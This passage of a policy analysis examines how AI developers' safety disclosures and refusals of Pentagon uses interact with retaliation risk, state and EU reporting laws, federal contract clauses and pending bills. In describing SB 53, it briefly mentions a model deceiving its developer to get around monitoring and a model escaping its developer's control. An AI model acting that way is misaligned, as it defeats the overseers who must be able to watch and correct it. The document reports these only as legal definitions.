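Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told its investors that good relations with government agencies were critical to its business, so it seems to have far more to lose than Anthropic did. Musk nevertheless supported the September call for a slowdown, and xAI supplies the Pentagon. This is what one would expect if companies thought refusing uses was much riskier than issuing warnings. But Musk may have had no objection to the Pentagon's terms, and he is a poor guide to how an ordinary chief executive weighs political risk.

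Firms also have far fewer chances to refuse a use than to disclose a risk. A developer can publish a warning at any time, but only a handful of companies have received a Pentagon offer they might refuse. If no other supplier publicly rejects the clause in 2027, suppliers may be afraid, they may agree with the clause, or officials may have no new contracts to offer.

### How to measure a chilling effect

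To measure whether AI firms have become quieter, a researcher would need to know what the firms had found as well as what they had published. The obvious method is to compare firms that depend heavily on federal business with firms that don't, before and after February 2026.

Suppose the first group published 40 of every 100 serious safety findings before the exclusion and 30 of every 100 afterwards, while the second group went from 40 to 38. Competition and other industry-wide pressures would explain a fall of about 2 points in both groups. The remaining 8 points in the first group would be a rough estimate of the chilling effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if the publication rates of both groups would have changed by the same amount without the exclusion.

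Counting publications alone could make a group look more open when it had become quieter. If the first group had also doubled its testing, it would now publish 60 of 200 findings, where it used to publish 40 of 100. The share it published would have fallen from 40% to 30%, and the number of hidden findings would have risen from 60 to 140. The researcher would therefore have to count tests too, partly because a company that stopped testing out of fear would be responding differently from one that withheld its findings.

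Comparing disclosures by AI firms that sell to the Pentagon with disclosures by those that don't would be difficult to do well. There are only a few leading developers, and they differ in much besides their government contracts. The Commerce Department's export controls can reach firms that sell nothing to the Pentagon, so those firms may be frightened too, and the comparison would then understate the effect. New laws in California and Europe have begun to require some safety reports, which could hide a fall in voluntary ones. Above all, companies would have to open their internal test records to an outsider, possibly under a promise of confidentiality.

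No one appears to have published such a comparison for AI companies. The nearest equivalent is Reuters' count of lawsuits by large law firms. Reuters could make that count because federal courts keep a public record of every case and the lawyers who bring it, whereas AI developers keep no such record of the tests they run.

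## Laws that require or protect disclosure and refusal

New reporting laws may eventually provide some of the records needed for such a comparison. California and the European Union already require AI developers to report certain dangers, and a similar law takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027. All three laws allow officials to punish a developer for failing to report, but none stops them from using a report against the developer that sent it.

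### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk when they release a model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model might do so, for example, by helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

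Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most types of incident involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

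A frightening test result is therefore usually not an incident. If Mythos Preview was large enough for SB 53 to cover it, Anthropic had to publish a summary of the model's catastrophic risks on release. But Anthropic and OpenAI would not have had to report the weaknesses in cryptography as incidents, because they had not yet harmed anyone. A developer that shelves a model after poor results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not have to publish the summary, because release triggers that requirement.

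New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, copies most of California's definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. That period also begins sooner, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, rather than on the day it discovers the incident, as in California. A developer therefore gains less by delaying the end of an investigation.

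Reports under New York's law go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Maria Vullo led the department when, according to the NRA, she coerced insurers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the department can write further rules for AI developers. The firm also warns that both state laws could face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

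The EU's AI Act covers smaller models too, because it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the US state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter ones failed. The state laws therefore mostly require other developers to publish what careful ones were already publishing.

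### How officials may use the reports

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Can the public request the reports? | No | No | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Limit on use in enforcement | None | None | None |
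| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protection for employees who report | Yes | None in this law | Yes, under EU whistleblower rules |

The state laws shield incident reports from the public much more effectively than from other officials. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send a report to the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but need not consider whether the recipient is in a dispute with the developer. A report could therefore reach the Commerce Department or the Pentagon without the developer's consent.

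New York's office must consider passing reports to the state attorney general, who can sue developers for breaking the law. In Europe, the AI Office both receives the reports and supervises the developers, and the Commission can fine a developer or make it withdraw a model.

Officials may have good reasons to use a report this way, because both states require large developers to follow their own published safety plans, and an incident report may show that a developer ignored its plan. But developers will also know this when they decide how much detail to include.

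The American fines are small compared with the losses a developer might fear. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a candid report will lead to retaliation costing $1 billion, its expected loss from reporting is $10 million, so even a certain fine of $1 million would not make reporting the cheaper choice. The European maximum would be about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. A fine that large could outweigh the $10 million expected loss if the developer thought the chance of being caught was above 1%.

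Both state laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This helps when officials pressure a company, because it may be tempted to describe its model as safer than it is. The ban does less about tests that a developer never runs. A large developer must run the tests in its published plan, but it writes the plan itself.

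### Protection for employees but not for their employers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An employee whom the developer then punishes has to show only that the report contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Judges deciding whether to grant temporary protection must consider the chilling effect on other employees, and the developer cannot suspend that protection by appealing. New York's final law left out whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

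The developer itself gets no such help. Suppose a safety researcher and the developer she works for each tell a federal agency about the same danger. If the developer fires her, it has to justify the dismissal with clear and convincing evidence. But if the agency ends the developer's contract, the burden of proof is on the developer. In *Am-Pro Protective Agency v. United States* (2002), a federal appeals court held that a contractor needs clear and convincing evidence to show that officials acted in bad faith.

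Legislators have some reason to treat employees and firms differently. A dismissed researcher may lose her only income, while a large developer can pay lawyers and usually has other customers. But the public loses the same information if either stays silent.

The state laws also do not cover the subject of the Pentagon dispute. Both exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's law does not apply to AI systems used only for military purposes. None of the three laws therefore clearly requires a developer to report that it considers its model too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and SB 53 probably would not protect an employee who reported it.

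### What a punished firm can do

Anthropic's lawsuits show that a constitutional claim can take months to protect a firm unless a court grants early relief. The California court issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, but its final ruling took 171 days. The D.C. Circuit refused early relief and ruled after 200 days. By then, the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude could have passed.

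A firm that wins in court can get an unconstitutional measure lifted, but it is unlikely to recover its losses, including sales lost while the measure was in force. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that people cannot sue federal officials for damages under the First Amendment over retaliation.

Administrative law lets judges cancel a decision that exceeds an agency's powers or lacks a reasonable explanation. It is much less useful against export controls, because Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that challenged the June order, sued only a week before the Commerce Department lifted it.

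Procedural rights also help less if judges treat violations as harmless. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic says in its rehearing petition that the D.C. Circuit majority excused procedural shortfalls because a fuller process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. On that reasoning, an official who has already made up his mind may lose little by skipping a hearing.

A company can file a contract protest with the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, which normally must decide within 100 days. But the office checks whether the agency followed the rules of the competition, and its rulings are only recommendations. A protest is little help to a supplier whose existing contract the agency ends "for convenience", which standard federal terms let it do without showing that the supplier was at fault.

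### Contracts that leave no room for refusal

Hegseth's January memorandum had already required an "any lawful use" provision at the Pentagon, and civilian agencies came close to adopting a similar term. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, published a draft clause for AI purchases. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) instructed contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities.

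The draft clause gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode conflicting commercial terms. It also applied well beyond the leading developers. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That company would have had to certify that the developer of its underlying AI model complied with the clause, even though the company had only accepted the developer's standard terms online.

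GSA softened its proposed AI contract clause in June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the new draft limits the licence to the work defined in each contract and to features the supplier already sells commercially. The draft also drops a ban on systems that refuse requests because of the supplier's own policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that an agency would have to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending its contract for cause. Under these terms, a developer could apparently sell to a civilian agency and keep the limits built into its ordinary product.

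The Pentagon worries that a model might refuse a task during an operation. Agencies also have a practical reason to want unrestricted terms. Without them, an agency that buys several models would have to follow a different list of prohibited uses for each, and a supplier might change its list later.

But a supplier that agrees to all lawful uses also accepts any gaps in the law, and the rules may change after it signs. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The same month, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act, which would put safeguards on AI-assisted lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance into law, according to *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). If the act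 passed, an "all lawful uses" clause would no longer cover whatever it prohibited, and a supplier worried about those uses would have less need for limits of its own.

#### Section 4713 and other suppliers

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier to refuse such a clause. According to The Vanguard USA's account of the petition, the majority interpreted "otherwise manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". Every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so each developer could fall within that wording. Anthropic argued that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

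The Secretary must still find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but that requirement is a weak safeguard because the majority was willing to accept a "clean break."

### Whether the pending bills would make reporting safer

Congress has not yet passed a general reporting law for AI developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that Anthropic's announcement about Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support one. Disclosure can thus burden a company by prompting legislation, which is not retaliation and also affects the company's competitors.

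Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require developers to send confidential incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. They would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was injured. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers that broke the rules. The maximum fine would be $1 million for each day of a violation, so a developer that reported a month late could be fined $30 million.

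The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The department that imposed the June export controls would therefore receive the reports and could halt a developer's work because of them. A developer that promptly reported an incident would do better than one caught hiding it, but could do worse than one that hid it and was never caught.

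The July bill would protect auditors that report weaknesses, but its reporting section offers developers no similar protection. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer then failed to make.

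Trahan has since revised the bill, and it now has two rivals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ in how hard it would be to hide a finding:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Concealment would often fail, so a developer would probably be better off reporting first. But the bill would also make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to others, and injured people might try to use a report as evidence.
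- Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations for testing and require approval before each release. A developer would have less chance of hiding a dangerous result, but officials who resented its report could delay the next approval.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testing but sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer would have little idea in advance which findings might lead the government to block its model.

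In all three cases, the bill would mainly make it riskier for a developer to stay silent. Hashim and colleagues do not describe a reduced penalty for a developer that comes forward or protection from retaliation by another agency. Universal testing could still help honest developers, because officials would also learn about their competitors' models and would have less reason to single out whoever disclosed first.

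The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would address incident reporting by large AI companies that supply the Pentagon. If the reports went to the Pentagon, such a supplier would be in an especially awkward position, because the Pentagon could exclude it under Section 4713. Reporting would probably benefit the supplier only if the law barred officials from treating an honest report as evidence that the supplier was untrustworthy.

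The House discussion draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act would have ordered a study of informal government pressure on AI firms, or "jawboning", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). A study could uncover private threats that never reach a court, but it would not give threatened companies any new protection.

The bills' chances improved in November, when Democrats won control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both totals are short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a law limiting the President's power over AI suppliers would need considerable Republican support.

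### How a law could protect firms that report

Congress could send the reports to a body that has no power over developers, just as pilots' reports go to NASA. California has partly done this. Its Office of Emergency Services cannot sue developers, but it can hand their reports to agencies that can. A stricter version would let the recipient share the technical details that others need to protect themselves while withholding the developer's name. However, there are so few leading developers that officials could often guess which one had reported. The recipient would also need a way to alert regulators quickly if a model was about to cause serious harm.

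Laws can also limit what officials may do with a report, as American law already does for cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, agencies generally may not regulate or penalise a company using information they obtained solely from its report to the federal cybersecurity agency, but they may act on facts they learn in other ways. A similar rule for AI would still let prosecutors pursue a developer that had broken the law if they found their own evidence.

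The main objection to such protections is that they can shelter wrongdoing. A developer might report a problem only to make prosecution harder, and the broadest immunity laws for polluters were associated with more toxic pollution. This is a good argument against forgiving the underlying violation, but a weaker one against a rule that protects only the report, excludes false or late reports and still requires the developer to repair the hazard. Even that rule would sometimes let a guilty company escape punishment, because investigators might never find the same evidence elsewhere.

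Promising immunity to developers that follow approved safety practices would be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's proposed federal framework depends on methods that do not yet exist for evaluating severe risks. Until they do, a developer could claim immunity for passing tests that missed those risks.

An agency could still punish a company in some unrelated way even if reports went to a separate recipient or their use as evidence were limited. Congress could borrow SB 53's rule for employees and require an agency that acts against a developer soon after the developer's report to prove that it would have acted anyway. In emergencies, the law could allow immediate restrictions if they were temporary and covered only the reported hazard. The Commerce Department could then have paused Fable while Anthropic repaired its safeguards, but it would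 have needed a separate justification to restrict Mythos 5.

Companies that refuse a use need a different protection, because they may have nothing to report. Congress could amend Section 4713 to adopt Judge Henderson's interpretation, so that officials could exclude a supplier for sabotage or deception but not for limits it had stated openly. The Pentagon could still end the contract and buy from someone else. It could also bar a particular model from a weapons system, even as part of another contractor's product, without declaring its maker a threat to national security.
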